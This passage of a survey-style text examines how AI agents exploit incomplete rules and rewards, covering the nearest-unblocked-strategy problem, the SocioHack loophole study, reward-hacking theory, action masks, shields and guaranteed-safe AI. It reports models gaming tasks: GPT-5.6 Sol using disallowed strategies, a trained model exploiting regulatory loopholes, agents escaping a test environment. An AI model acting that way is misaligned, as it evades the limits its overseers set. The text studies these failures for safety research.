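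Language models have made the prediction much easier than it was in 2018. *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stańczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) notes that these models absorb many signals about norms from their training text, but it still finds gaps. A model may suggest a bar to someone in a place that prohibits alcohol, and the meanings of "harmful" and "bias" in a rule such as "no harmful bias" depend on context. Even a model that predicts the norm correctly may lack a reason to follow it. The mover could lose a job for ignoring a norm, but GPT-5.6 Sol used disallowed strategies in METR's tasks even though it could read what they disallowed. Getting a model to count condemnation as a loss is therefore the harder half of the proposal, and it brings back the problem of choosing a reward.

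Implied terms do not stop determined people from using loopholes either. *can we rely on law*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, gives examples from arms control and trade. In 2022 the United States restricted exports of AI chips to China according to how fast the chips exchange data, and Nvidia designed two chips that stayed within the limit. The United States tightened the limit in 2023, Nvidia produced another compliant chip, and the United States introduced a new licensing scheme in 2025. When American regulators extended a blacklist to companies in which a listed firm owned at least 50%, some firms set up shell companies with 49.9% ownership.

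According to the essay, legal systems respond in two ways. They draft more detailed rules in advance, which takes time and gives people new boundaries to work around. They also adopt broad standards that a judge applies afterwards, such as the ban in the Biological Weapons Convention on agents of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. Such standards cover unforeseen cases, but someone has to consider each case on its merits. The essay warns that AI could produce too many plausible workarounds for courts to hear. A training run can produce thousands of attempts in a day, so a standard works there only if a program does the judging.

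### Prohibitions added one at a time

A designer who cannot list every prohibition can start with a few and add another whenever something goes wrong. Arbital's article explains why this process may never end. Its example is an AI meant to make people happy, whose programmers can see and correct its plans before it acts.

At first the AI tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. The programmers give it more computing power, and it starts planning to give people heroin. They attach a penalty of 100 points to any event in which it gives people heroin, so it plans to use cocaine instead. They extend the penalty to every prohibited drug, and it plans research into a new drug that is not prohibited. They extend it again to all psychoactive drugs that the AI might force on people. The AI then plans to build a separate machine to hand out drugs, then to pay humans to do it, then to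 run an advertising campaign so that people take heroin voluntarily. After the programmers penalize persuading people to use drugs, the AI goes back to helping landladies, and the problem seems solved. By the time it thinks of altering human brains to produce their own opiates, it has become too capable for the programmers to edit it against its will.

Suppose the happiness score gives heroin 100 points, cocaine 98, a new drug 95 and jokes 10. Penalising heroin lowers its score to 0, so cocaine now scores highest. Jokes score highest only after the programmers have penalised every option worth more than 10, including options that the AI cannot yet carry out. As the AI becomes more capable, it can carry out more of these options, so a list that covered every available option last year may miss some today.

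The article calls this the *nearest unblocked strategy* problem, though it says only that the next-best option "may be" very similar to the blocked one. The strategy with the second-highest score could be quite different. The replacement will be similar if similar behaviours get similar scores, as with heroin and cocaine. It will also tend to be similar if the agent learns by making small changes to its current policy, as most reinforcement learning programs do.

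It expects the problem under three conditions:

- The agent chooses actions for their consequences, or some other search is at work that can come upon a similar strategy when it finds the original blocked.
- The domain is *rich*, meaning that a strategy has too many relevant neighbours for the designers to be certain that they have described them all.
- The designers have not given the AI an exact definition of what they value.

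Tic-tac-toe does not meet the richness condition. A designer who wants to keep an agent out of the centre square can check the other eight squares and confirm that none is equivalent to it. The centre lies on four of the eight winning lines, a corner on three and the middle of a side on two. In this game, the designer can list all the prohibitions or all the permissions.

Chess allows many strategies, but its rules define exactly which final positions count as wins, so nobody has to keep patching a chess program's definition of a good position. A weak program could still replace a banned mistake with a similar one. If it kept moving its queen to the right edge of the board for some bad reason, banning that move might well lead it to move the queen to the left edge instead.

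### Whether the problem is confined to maximisers

A commenter on the article called Paul accepts the example but draws a different conclusion from it. He is very probably Paul Christiano, since the exchange turns to "approval agents", a design Christiano had proposed. He agrees that maximising some goal while ruling out bad solutions with an ad hoc penalty "looks totally doomed". He takes this as an argument against building an AI that pursues an explicit, directly defined goal, and he expects reasonable people to be working on other designs. He writes that anyone who wants something they cannot define explicitly seems to need a system that doesn't maximise anything explicitly defined. An approval agent, for example, would take whichever action its overseer would rate most highly.

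The article's author replied that the two of them seemed to disagree about whether advanced agents will maximize anything over a rich space of options. He thought they would, and suspected that approval agents would too once someone worked out the design in detail. He said he would make clear in the article that the problem depends on this assumption.

The objection limits the argument, but less for learned agents than it may seem, because "some other search" covers training as well as the finished agent. The robot arm that forced open its disabled gripper had no goal and compared no consequences. It was enough that the evolutionary algorithm kept whatever scored well. Much of the training of current language models also uses an explicit score from a grader as the reward, so it meets the condition whether or not the resulting model is a maximiser.

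### Teaching a prohibition by example

A designer could keep the prohibitions and have the agent generalise from them. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a post on LessWrong, describes a cleaning robot that rushes through its work and breaks a white vase. Its owners prohibit breaking white vases, and it breaks a blue one. They then prohibit breaking blue vases, then red ones, then mauve-turquoise ones. The post proposes giving the robot these prohibitions as examples and letting it work out the general rule, which is presumably that it shouldn't break vases. Even the first prohibition requires some learning, since the robot has to recognise a white vase in any room and any light.

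Learning programs tend to prefer simple patterns that fit their examples, and "no vases" is simpler than a list of colours. But one participant in the discussion points out that the unintended pattern is sometimes simpler. If people deliver reward by pressing a button, "reward comes from the button" fits everything the agent has seen, and an agent that learns this pattern has a reason to control the button. The post leaves open whether an agent would learn the intended restrictions or learn to manipulate the human. Arbital's article is pessimistic, arguing that a set of human examples is unlikely to cover every way a strategy can be bad. That is an empirical claim about how well learned concepts generalise, and the story about heroin does not test it.

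### Exploits and patches in simulated rule systems

Changing rules to close one loophole can open others. A comment on the same post describes an example from the early 1980s involving Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that designed fleets for a naval wargame. The rules required each fleet to keep a minimum share of its tonnage out of the battle as fuel tenders. Following Eurisko's designs, Lenat used warships as tenders and swapped them with damaged ships from the front line. The rules explicitly allowed this, but players had only done it in desperation. For 1982 the organisers made the swap slower. Lenat reports that the rule changes opened more loopholes than they closed. One new loophole was to have a damaged ship sink itself so that it would not reduce the fleet's agility.

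Liu and colleagues studied the same cycle in SocioHack, a collection of 72 simulated rule systems. They based 32 on real regulations in which people had found loopholes that authorities later closed by amendment, such as the American rule on when company insiders may trade shares. The researchers removed those amendments and kept them as a hidden answer key. Another 20 systems contain loopholes the researchers planted, and the last 20 retell those systems in invented settings such as a magical academy.

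In each round of training, Qwen3-30B-A3B, a fairly small language model, reads the rules, the scoring system and the current prohibitions, and writes six plans for scoring highly. Its instructions do not mention loopholes. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, translates each plan into actions from a hidden list, works out the consequences from a hidden description of the system, and adds up the points. Plans that violate a prohibition earn no reward, and the others earn more the higher they score. Gemini then turns every successful exploit into a new prohibition for the next round. After ten rounds, Qwen has written 60 plans for each system.

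Liu and colleagues compared this training with three methods that use the same number of plans but never change the model's weights. The table gives the average share of hidden amendments that the plans matched.

| Method | Real regulations | Planted loopholes | Invented settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |
| All plans in one batch, no prohibitions added | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
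| Repeated prompting with the growing list of prohibitions | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Evolutionary search over plans | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |

On the real regulations, the model found the most loopholes with training, and 90.85% of the resulting plans matched some hidden amendment. But the untrained model had already found 53.75% in a single batch, so it could find most of these loopholes without training. It may have read about some of them, since they are on public record. Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the untrained model also did well in the invented settings, where the single batch scored more than eight points higher than training.

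The results for repeated prompting fit Arbital's condition about search. On the real regulations, a model that saw the growing list of prohibitions but did not learn from its scores found fewer loopholes than the single batch did. A model that saw the same kind of list and was also trained found the most. The model seems to have needed the reward as well as the prohibitions to push it towards new loopholes.

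Liu and colleagues multiplied the points that each system deducts for bad outcomes by factors from 0 to 20. Larger penalties delayed the first successful loophole, but the model eventually matched roughly the same share of amendments.

The model's built-in refusals are also a kind of prohibition, and they depended heavily on wording. The model often refused when the researchers asked it outright to hack a system and find a loophole, but it almost never refused when they asked for a high score, even though the plans it then wrote exploited loopholes.

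The researchers also extended training to 100 rounds on five of the real regulations. The results only partly support their conclusion that the cycle of exploits and patches does not settle down. New loopholes kept accumulating, up to 65 for airline tickets, but most of the highest scores came early. By the last round, the share of plans that passed was zero in four of the five systems and 17% in the fifth. The zeros could mean that the patches had closed every loophole this model could find, or that the prohibitions, 58 of them for drug patents, had left it unable to write any acceptable plan.

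Better patches might have ended the cycle sooner. Many of Gemini's prohibitions addressed the part of a plan that showed up in the score but not the underlying mechanism, so later plans could use the same mechanism, described in more compliant language. Automated patching converges in some other settings. SocioHack is therefore good evidence that a list of weak patches stays incomplete, but weaker evidence about what a careful regulator could achieve.

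The results also depend on Gemini's judgments of which plans matched which amendments. Human reviewers agreed with Gemini on 93 of 100 sampled pairs, but the two people who labelled the pairs agreed with each other on only 83. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may give too much credit to broad strategies. The airline plan received credit for nine of ten amendments based on one paragraph, part of which is a passing remark about comparing fuel surcharges. A separate check suggests that the model had not simply learned what Gemini rates highly. When shown two plans and asked which one the simulator would score higher, the model was right 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance.

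Nobody tried these plans on a real airline or tax office. Liu and colleagues present them as evidence of a mechanism, not as an estimate of economic damage.

### Whether graders can keep up with tools

A good enough grader could still withhold reward from unintended strategies that incomplete rules allow. But Wang and Huang (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* that graders will cover less and less of what matters as agents gain tools. They build on a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom about jobs that are only partly measurable. If a school pays its teachers by test scores, they spend more time on test preparation and less on teaching creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may serve the school better.

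In Wang and Huang's model, the quality of a piece of work has N dimensions, and the designer attaches a weight wᵢ to each. The grader covers K of them, with reward weights rᵢ. The agent divides a limited budget of effort among all N as if its own weights were

- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a dimension that the grader covers
- (1 − λ)wᵢ for a dimension that it doesn't

where λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the grader rather than the designer's purpose drives the agent. The agent's weight on an uncovered dimension is always too low relative to the others, so it puts too little effort there.

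Suppose a designer values correct code and readable code equally, but the tests check only correctness. Let the designer's two weights and the reward weight all be 1, let λ be ½, and let quality grow with the square root of effort. The agent's weights are then 1 for correctness and ½ for readability. It divides its effort in proportion to the squares of these weights, which gives a split of 80 to 20. The designer would prefer 50 to 50, and the total value is about 5% lower than it would be with that split. If λ is 0.9, the split is 99 to 1 and the loss is about 23%. Wang and Huang show that some distortion is inevitable in their model, but how serious it is depends on λ.

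Wang and Huang base this on axioms that they think no alignment researcher should deny. Quality has at least two dimensions, the grader covers fewer than all of them, the agent responds to the grader, and its resources are finite. The argument depends most on the axiom about the grader, which assumes from the start that something valuable goes unmeasured. They accept that this axiom can fail in formal verification, where a program proves that software meets its specification, but they consider full coverage unrealistic for general AI.

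Another of Wang and Huang's axioms is that at least a fixed fraction α of the pairs of tools adds a new dimension of quality, such as whether the agent uses the output of a search correctly in a spreadsheet. T tools form T(T − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of dimensions is at least T + αT(T − 1)/2. Wang and Huang also assume that evaluating each dimension uses some minimum amount of the evaluation budget. If that budget grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of dimensions that the grader covers falls towards zero. In the next table, α is 1, the number of dimensions equals the minimum, and the designer can evaluate five dimensions per tool.

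| Tools | Dimensions of quality | Dimensions covered | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 50 | 91% |
| 100 | 5,050 | 500 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 500,500 | 5,000 | 1% |

The algebra is sound, but Wang and Huang's defense of the fixed fraction doesn't fully support it. They point out that tools which never interact would give an agent no advantage. This rules out a fraction of zero, but not one that shrinks as the number of tools grows. If each of T tools interacts with at most ten others, there are at most 5T interacting pairs, and a budget that grows in proportion to T can keep up.

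They also answer the objection that one score for the whole result could cover every interaction at once, arguing that a single number carries only one dimension of information, so K equals 1 however sophisticated the grader is. This does not follow even in their own model. If the score adds up all the qualities using the designer's own weights, an agent that maximises it divides its effort exactly as the designer wants. The result of a game of Go is a single number and leaves nothing out. A designer who had such a score for office work would have no problem to begin with, but a score's adequacy depends on whether it ranks outcomes correctly, and counting its dimensions does not settle that.

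Wang and Huang also claim that reward hacking worsens without limit as coverage falls. They cite their earlier result, but it shows only that distortion exists whenever coverage is incomplete, not that it grows as coverage shrinks. Their measure of coverage also counts every dimension equally, whereas a sensible designer would evaluate the important ones first. Their theory makes the testable prediction that the same model with more tools should do worse on qualities that nobody evaluates, but they report no experiment. Their advice to expand evaluation whenever an agent receives new tools is reasonable even if coverage never approaches zero.

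### What an incomplete list can still do

The argument shows that nobody can list all acceptable or all unacceptable behaviour in a rich domain, at least for an agent whose training searches for a high score. It depends on the counting, the combinations and the gaps in general rules, but not on Wang and Huang's theorem. Many restrictions can still be useful. A ban on one action removed 94% of the small robot's policies, and it would be just as effective even if some of the remaining 6% were bad.

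Forgetting a prohibition is also more dangerous than forgetting a permission, because the agent may do harm rather than only miss an opportunity, though that opportunity may be a Move 37. Arbital's article therefore recommends that an AI work within categories that people have actively approved, rather than do anything they have not yet banned. *can we rely on law* likewise counts licensing regimes, which forbid whatever they do not permit, among the most effective ways to reduce loopholes.

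Permissions can also allow unintended actions, because each one covers a category of actions. The essay's example is the category "peaceful space-launch vehicle", which North Korea and Iran used to design the parts of an intercontinental missile within a civil satellite programme. Making a permission narrow enough for someone to examine everything it allows, as in tic-tac-toe, makes it safer but less useful.

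A restriction can also completely prevent one kind of action without describing good behaviour. The company could remove the assistant program's email command. This would stop the program from emailing records to strangers, provided that none of its other commands can send a message. It would also stop the program from answering complaints by email, and it would not define good customer service.

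## What hard limits on actions guarantee

The company that removes its assistant's email command is using the simplest kind of hard limit, a ban on a named action. More elaborate methods cap how often something bad happens, or block actions that could lead to it many steps later. Researchers have proved theorems about all of these methods, but a designer needs to know the assumptions about the environment behind each theorem.

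### Removing actions

*Action masking* needs a rule that identifies the forbidden actions in each state. A policy network gives every action a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives an example with four actions that all score 1, so each has a probability of 25%. If the rules forbid the third action, the mask replaces its score with a large negative number, such as −100,000,000, before softmax runs. The probability of that action falls to almost zero, and the other three rise to 33% each.

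While an action is masked, the agent can't take it, however much reward it would earn. Huang and Ontañón also prove that learning still works, because each update is a correct step towards higher return for the masked policy.

"A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms" compares masks with penalties in a small strategy game, in which a worker earns points by harvesting resources and carrying them to a base. The agent had to choose which square to send a command to, and usually only two squares held a unit it could command. On the largest map, with 576 squares, a random choice was valid about once in 288 tries. The table gives the average score per game. For penalties, it shows the best result from four penalty sizes, including zero.

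| Map | Trained with a mask | Trained with a penalty | Mask removed after training | Invalid choices per game after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40 | 40 | 33.5 | 64 |
| 10 × 10 | 40 | 0.5 | 25.9 | 129 |
| 16 × 16 | 40 | 1 | 17.3 | 165 |
| 24 × 24 | 40 | 0.5 | 17.4 | 150 |

The penalties mostly stopped the agent from issuing invalid commands, but on the larger maps it hardly ever found the harvest. With the largest penalty, the agent on the smallest map issued no invalid commands and scored nothing. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) describes a related problem with training without a mask. When training makes an action less likely in states where it is invalid, the action also becomes less likely in states the agent has not yet visited, where it may be valid. An agent that has learned not to try "open door" in a hundred rooms without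 doors may hardly ever try it when it reaches a room with one.

The last two columns show that the guarantee holds only while the mask is in place. A game lasted at most 200 steps, so once the mask was removed, the agent spent most of its turns on the larger maps issuing commands that the mask had blocked. This happens because training leaves the score of a masked action unchanged. In the four-action example, if the agent takes the first action and earns a reward of 1, a full-sized update changes the scores to 1.67, 0.67, 1 and 0.67. Without the mask, the forbidden third action would then have a probability of 23%, higher than two of the permitted actions.

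A mask also covers only the actions its designers listed. Huang and Ontañón masked the choices of unit and target, but their agent could still issue commands that were invalid in other ways. The robot arm with the disabled gripper could no longer open it directly, but still got it open by forcing it against a box.

### Capping the average

Some bad events are tolerable if they are rare enough. A *constrained Markov decision process*, which *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits to Eitan Altman's work in the late 1990s, adds a cost function and a threshold to the usual tuple. The cost might be 1 for each collision, or it might grow as a robot nears a wall. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the problem for episodes of H steps:

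maximise E[r₁ + … + r_H] subject to E[c₁ + … + c_H] ≤ κ

Here rₜ and cₜ are the reward and the cost at step t, and κ is the threshold. Training searches for the highest-scoring policy among those whose expected cost is at most κ. One common method penalizes the cost and adjusts the penalty until the average cost meets the threshold.

A policy that satisfies the constraint is safe on average, which can be a weak guarantee. Suppose the cost is 1 per collision and κ is 1. A robot that has no collisions in 99% of its episodes and 100 in each of the others averages one collision per episode, so it satisfies the constraint. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) also uses a stricter measure, *conditional value at risk*, which averages over only a set share of the worst cases. In its worst 5% of episodes, this robot averages 20 collisions. Capping that average at 1 would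 exclude the robot's policy but still allow a policy that has 100 collisions in one episode out of 2,000.

Discounting leaves another gap in the guarantee. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) discounts costs as well as rewards, so later violations count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a cost of 1 per violation, an agent that follows the rule for 50 steps and then breaks it at every step forever has a total cost of only about 0.05.

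An agent trained to maximize reward also tends to take as much risk as a cap allows. Suppose the can-collecting robot's battery runs low ten times in a run, and each search on a low battery carries a 1% risk of needing rescue. Searching still brings in nearly twice as many cans as waiting. Under a cap of 0.05 expected rescues per run, the best policy searches five times and waits five times, which puts expected rescues exactly at the cap.

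A threshold of zero removes all these gaps. Costs cannot be negative, so an average of zero rules out even rare violations and makes the constraint a hard limit on the finished policy. As with penalties, though, an agent that learns by trial and error will still incur some costs during training.

### Shields

A mask that forbids a car from driving off a cliff won't help if the car is already going too fast to stop. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) adapted *shields* to learning agents. A shield blocks any action that could make a violation unavoidable later.

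Their main example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre per second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while a valve is open. The agent opens and closes the valve and tries to save energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and to limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The designer and a program build the shield in stages:

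1. The designer writes the safety rules in *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. G(level < 100), for example, means that the level stays below 100 at every step.
2. The designer also writes an *abstraction*, a simplified model of what the environment can do after each action. For the tank, it contains the limits on the flows.
3. A program combines the two into a game in which one player controls the valve and the other controls the water. For the tank, the game has 602 states.
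4. The program finds every state from which the valve player can avoid breaking a rule for ever, however the water behaves. These are the *winning* states.
5. While the agent runs, the shield permits an action only if it is certain to lead to a winning state.

The finished shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. At 94 litres, three seconds of inflow at 2 litres per second with no outflow would bring the level to 100. If the level gets too low, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because closing it at 3 litres could leave the tank empty three seconds later. The program derived both numbers from the rules and the flow limits. This makes a shield much more useful than a list of forbidden actions that someone has to work out by hand.

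A shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or let it choose freely and replace any unsafe choice. In the second case, the agent may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, so Alshiekh and colleagues say this kind of shield must stay on after training, like the mask in the strategy game.

With the shield, the system provably never breaks the rules as long as the environment does only what the abstraction allows. The shield also provably blocks no more than it has to. Each blocked action would risk a violation in at least one environment that fits the abstraction, whatever the agent did next.

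Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields only in simulation. Where they report build times, the programs took two seconds or less to build a shield. A shielded car never crashed and learned faster than an unshielded one, which was still hitting walls at the end of training. In the submarine game Seaquest, the shield prevented every violation of two rules about surfacing without changing the agent's score. These results are encouraging, but they provide little evidence about shields with faulty models. In the two grid worlds, for instance, the researchers gave the program a precise model of the environment.

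### A shield with the wrong model

Suppose a robot must walk 100 steps along the edge of a pit. Its shield uses a model in which every step lands where the robot aims, so the shield forbids only steps aimed into the pit. The real floor is slightly wet, and the robot has a 1% chance of slipping into the pit at each step. The chance that it falls during the walk is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, even though the shield allowed every step. To bring the risk for the whole walk below 1%, the chance of slipping would have to be about 0.01% per step.

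The theorem about shields doesn't cover this robot because the floor behaves in a way the model excludes. In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, an observation that contradicts the abstraction sends the game to a "paradise state", which counts as a permanent win for the controller, so the shield permits every action from then on. They chose this because a controller cannot guarantee anything in an environment that might behave in any way.

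The designer could add slipping to the model. The shield would then keep the robot far enough from the edge that a single slip could not take it into the pit. But if the only route to the goal runs along the edge, the robot can no longer reach the goal. When the model accounts for more accidents, the guarantee applies to more real environments, but the shield usually blocks more useful actions.

A designer can include in a model only the accidents they think of. OpenAI's team did not expect seekers to ride on boxes, so a shield based on the team's understanding of the hide-and-seek arena would probably have let them climb on. Likewise, a model of Bird and Layzell's circuit that left out the office computers could not have represented the radio. Alshiekh and colleagues say the main drawback of their method is that it needs an approximate model. They argue that such a model is unavoidable whenever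 the safety of an action depends on the state of the environment, and this seems right.

### When two models disagree about what is better

Agents can also use a model of the environment to plan, or train entirely inside one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) asks when an error in such a model can make a worse policy look better. Let J_T(π) be the expected return of policy π when the environment follows model T. Two models T and T′ are *exploitable* if there are two policies π and π′ such that

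J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

For example, suppose a robot can reach its goal along the edge of a pit for a reward of 10, or by a slower, safe route for a reward of 8. A planner that trusts a model without slipping will choose the edge. On the real floor, the robot survives the edge only 37% of the time, so the expected reward for that route is 3.7, which is worse than the 8 for the safe route.

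The paper proves that such reversals are nearly unavoidable when the policy set is large. The theorem applies to any policy set that contains an *open set*, meaning some policy together with every small adjustment of its probabilities. For such a policy set, every pair of models is exploitable unless the two models rank all policies identically or all policies are equally good under at least one of them.

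The proof uses the direction in which a small adjustment to a policy raises its return fastest under each model. If the two models' directions differ anywhere in the open set, some adjustment raises the return under one model and lowers it under the other, so the policies before and after the adjustment are a reversed pair. Avoiding reversed pairs therefore requires the directions to match throughout the open set. Because the return is a ratio of polynomials in the policy's probabilities, directions that match throughout the open set must match everywhere. The two models would then rank all policies identically, which is the case the theorem excludes.

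The result also holds for the set of all policies within any fixed distance of the best return, so confining the agent to good policies does not help. It holds for almost deterministic policies too. An ordinary action mask doesn't generally avoid the result either. A robot that loses one of its four actions can still vary the probabilities of the other three, so its smaller policy set contains an open set of its own. A parallel theorem holds for pairs of reward functions.

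This result is less alarming than the title suggests, because the reversed pair may differ by a negligible amount, and training may never come near either policy. The paper therefore defines a relaxed version. Two models are *ε-exploitable* only if they disagree about some pair of policies and each model prefers its own favourite by more than ε. Let δ be the largest difference between the two models' predictions for any single action, measured as the share of probability they assign differently. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, no such disagreement is possible as long as 1/(1 − γ) is at most

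H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is the *effective horizon*, roughly the number of steps ahead that matter to the agent. A discount factor of 0.9 gives 10 steps and 0.99 gives 100. If the designer accepts disagreements of up to one point of return, ε is 1 and the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ.

| Largest error in any prediction, δ | Safe horizon when ε = 1 |
|---|---|
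| 10% | 4 steps |
| 1% | 11 steps |
| 0.1% | 33 steps |
| 0.01% | 101 steps |

A model has to become 100 times more accurate to make the safe horizon about ten times longer. The paper constructs a two-state worst case to show that no better general bound exists. The agent earns 1 per step until it falls into a dead end. In one model, the first action is safe and the second leads to the dead end with probability δ. The other model swaps the two actions. With δ at 1% and an effective horizon of 100 steps, the safe action in each model is worth 100 and the other about 50. The models' predictions for any single step differ by at most one percentage point, but the value of each action differs between them by about half the achievable return.

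Most pairs of models will do better than this worst case, and the theorems cover only environments with finitely many states and actions. The theorems also do not show that shields fail, because a shield does not need to rank policies correctly. A shield with a very crude model can still keep the robot out of the pit if it accounts for every slip up to a certain size.

### Proofs for more capable systems

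*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this approach from water tanks to advanced AI. In the proposal, a *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* uses the model to check whether the system meets the specification. The verifier may prove that the system always does, or only put an upper limit on the probability that it fails. The system can be trained in any way and can even remain a black box.

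Dalrymple and colleagues begin by arguing that testing can find failures but cannot show that none are left. They report that OpenAI and outside experts evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They compare today's AI with early bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and the rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had a deeper theory. The comparison supports the value of theory, though a bridge is much easier to model than an economy or a crowd of people.

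"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models on a scale from 0 to 5. Level 0 has no explicit model, level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, and level 4 is a model with a formal proof that it fits the laws of physics. The paper also ranks specifications from 0 to 7, where level 7 would encode everything that people might want in every context. Engineers already write specifications for narrow properties, such as avoiding collisions or keeping a drone inside a region. A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is far harder to specify, because whether advice does harm depends on the person who follows it. The higher levels of specification face the same problem as trying to list all acceptable behaviour.

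Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by noting that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each of n steps, a proven policy still meets the specification with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This guarantee can be weak. An error rate of 1% over 100 steps gives 37%, the same as for the walk beside the pit. For human behaviour, they suggest that the model list a range of things each person might do and that the verifier check them all. A wider range makes the proof more trustworthy but allows fewer plans to pass, as with the slippery floor.

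They also argue that an AI could be seriously dangerous only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, and that in such a world accurate models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because an AI needs to predict the results of only the one plan it chooses, whereas a verifier has to cover every relevant effect of whatever the AI might do. Their final reply is stronger. Every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and building a world model at least means writing them down where other people can examine them.

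*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the position paper's co-authors, identifies two critiques as the most substantive. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the proposal has only moved the problem of safety "around a bit", because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather spend the effort on working out directly what could go wrong. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that engineers have known the practical limits of formal verification for decades. He is extremely sceptical that it will give strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term.

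Both sides accept that a proof depends on its model, and they mainly disagree about whether a formal model is worth the work. It clearly is for the water tank, because a few flow limits describe everything relevant and the program finds consequences that a person could miss. For harmful advice, the hard part is mostly writing the model and the specification, and a verifier helps little with that.

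*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that a system cannot be safe, trusted and an artificial general intelligence at once, under strict definitions of each. A safe system never makes a false claim, a trusted system is one that people assume to be safe, and an artificial general intelligence always matches or exceeds human capability. The theorem does not affect more modest guarantees, such as a proof that a tank never overflows.

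Some researchers hope to learn the models instead of writing them. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that improve a predictive model while building a simpler, symbolic version for a verifier to check. It cites work in which researchers could measure the error of a learned model, which would help a designer estimate how far ahead an agent can safely plan. The paper is a research proposal and does not demonstrate a working system.

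The largest practical attempt, the *Safeguarded AI* programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has changed direction. ARIA committed £59 million to the programme, which Dalrymple led and which was partly intended to develop a general-purpose method for producing AI systems with such guarantees. ARIA cancelled that part while still selecting a team, so the change is not evidence that the original plan was impossible. In an interview of 28 November, ARIA (2025) described a broader set of mathematical tools for checking software, hardware and systems of several agents. In 2026 ARIA expected the first applications to be in cybersecurity and microelectronics. Chips and programs are artificial systems with exact descriptions, so the critics' question about whether the model matches reality is easier to answer there, though not always easy.

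### What a limit buys and what it costs

The main advantage of a hard limit is that it does not depend on the reward. With a penalty of 100 for a flat battery, the can-collecting robot searches at risks of up to about 1%. If its owner doubles the reward per can, it searches at risks of up to 1.9%. A mask that blocks searching with a low battery works equally well at any reward, including a faulty one. This is a strong reason to prefer a hard limit to a penalty when an outcome is easy to name and terrible if it happens even once.

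A hard limit on actions rules out an outcome only if it blocks every route to that outcome. This makes it difficult for designers of test environments to cut an agent off from the outside world. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test left a supposedly isolated environment.

Hard limits also block some useful behaviour. A robot whose mask rules out searching on a low battery leaves cans behind even on days when it could have fetched them safely. The tank's shield prevents the valve from opening at 94 litres, even though somebody might be running a bath. Designers can reduce this problem with a more detailed model, since a shield that accounted for the bath could let the valve open, but they then depend on more details being right.

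Limits also don't change the agent's reward. A shield with the right rules could keep the CoastRunners boat from hitting other boats or going the wrong way along the track. But without a rule against circling in the lagoon, a boat that could circle there safely would still earn more than one that finished the race.

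## What a reward function can express, and when an imperfect one is safe to optimise

Hard limits don't change the reward, so a designer who wants the boat to finish the race may prefer to improve the reward itself. How much it can be improved depends partly on whether any reward function can express the task, even when the designer knows exactly what they want. If one can, the reward actually used will usually still be a proxy, and more training on a proxy may worsen performance on the intended task.

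### Two doors and a robot without memory

Many researchers in reinforcement learning accept the *reward hypothesis*, the idea that maximising an expected sum of rewards can represent any goal. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) examine this hypothesis by imagining a designer, Alice, who must convey a task to a learning agent, Bob, through a reward alone. The reward must be *Markov*, meaning it depends only on the current state and action, as R(s, a) does.

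Even for a small task, there may be no reward function that expresses what Alice wants. Suppose a robot walks back and forth between two rooms, and in each room it leaves the door either open or shut. Alice wants exactly one door open and doesn't mind which. The state is the room the robot is in. Over a whole run, let the robot earn *a* in total for leaving the first door open or *b* for leaving it shut, and *c* or *d* for the same choices at the second door.

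| First door | Second door | Return | Acceptable to Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Shut | a + d | Yes |
| Shut | Open | b + c | Yes |
| Open | Open | a + c | No |
| Shut | Shut | b + d | No |

The two acceptable returns add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the two unacceptable ones. Alice therefore cannot choose numbers that make both acceptable policies score higher than both unacceptable ones. Abel and colleagues use a task of the same form and also mention a more familiar one, in which an agent on a grid may choose any direction but should then keep moving in it.

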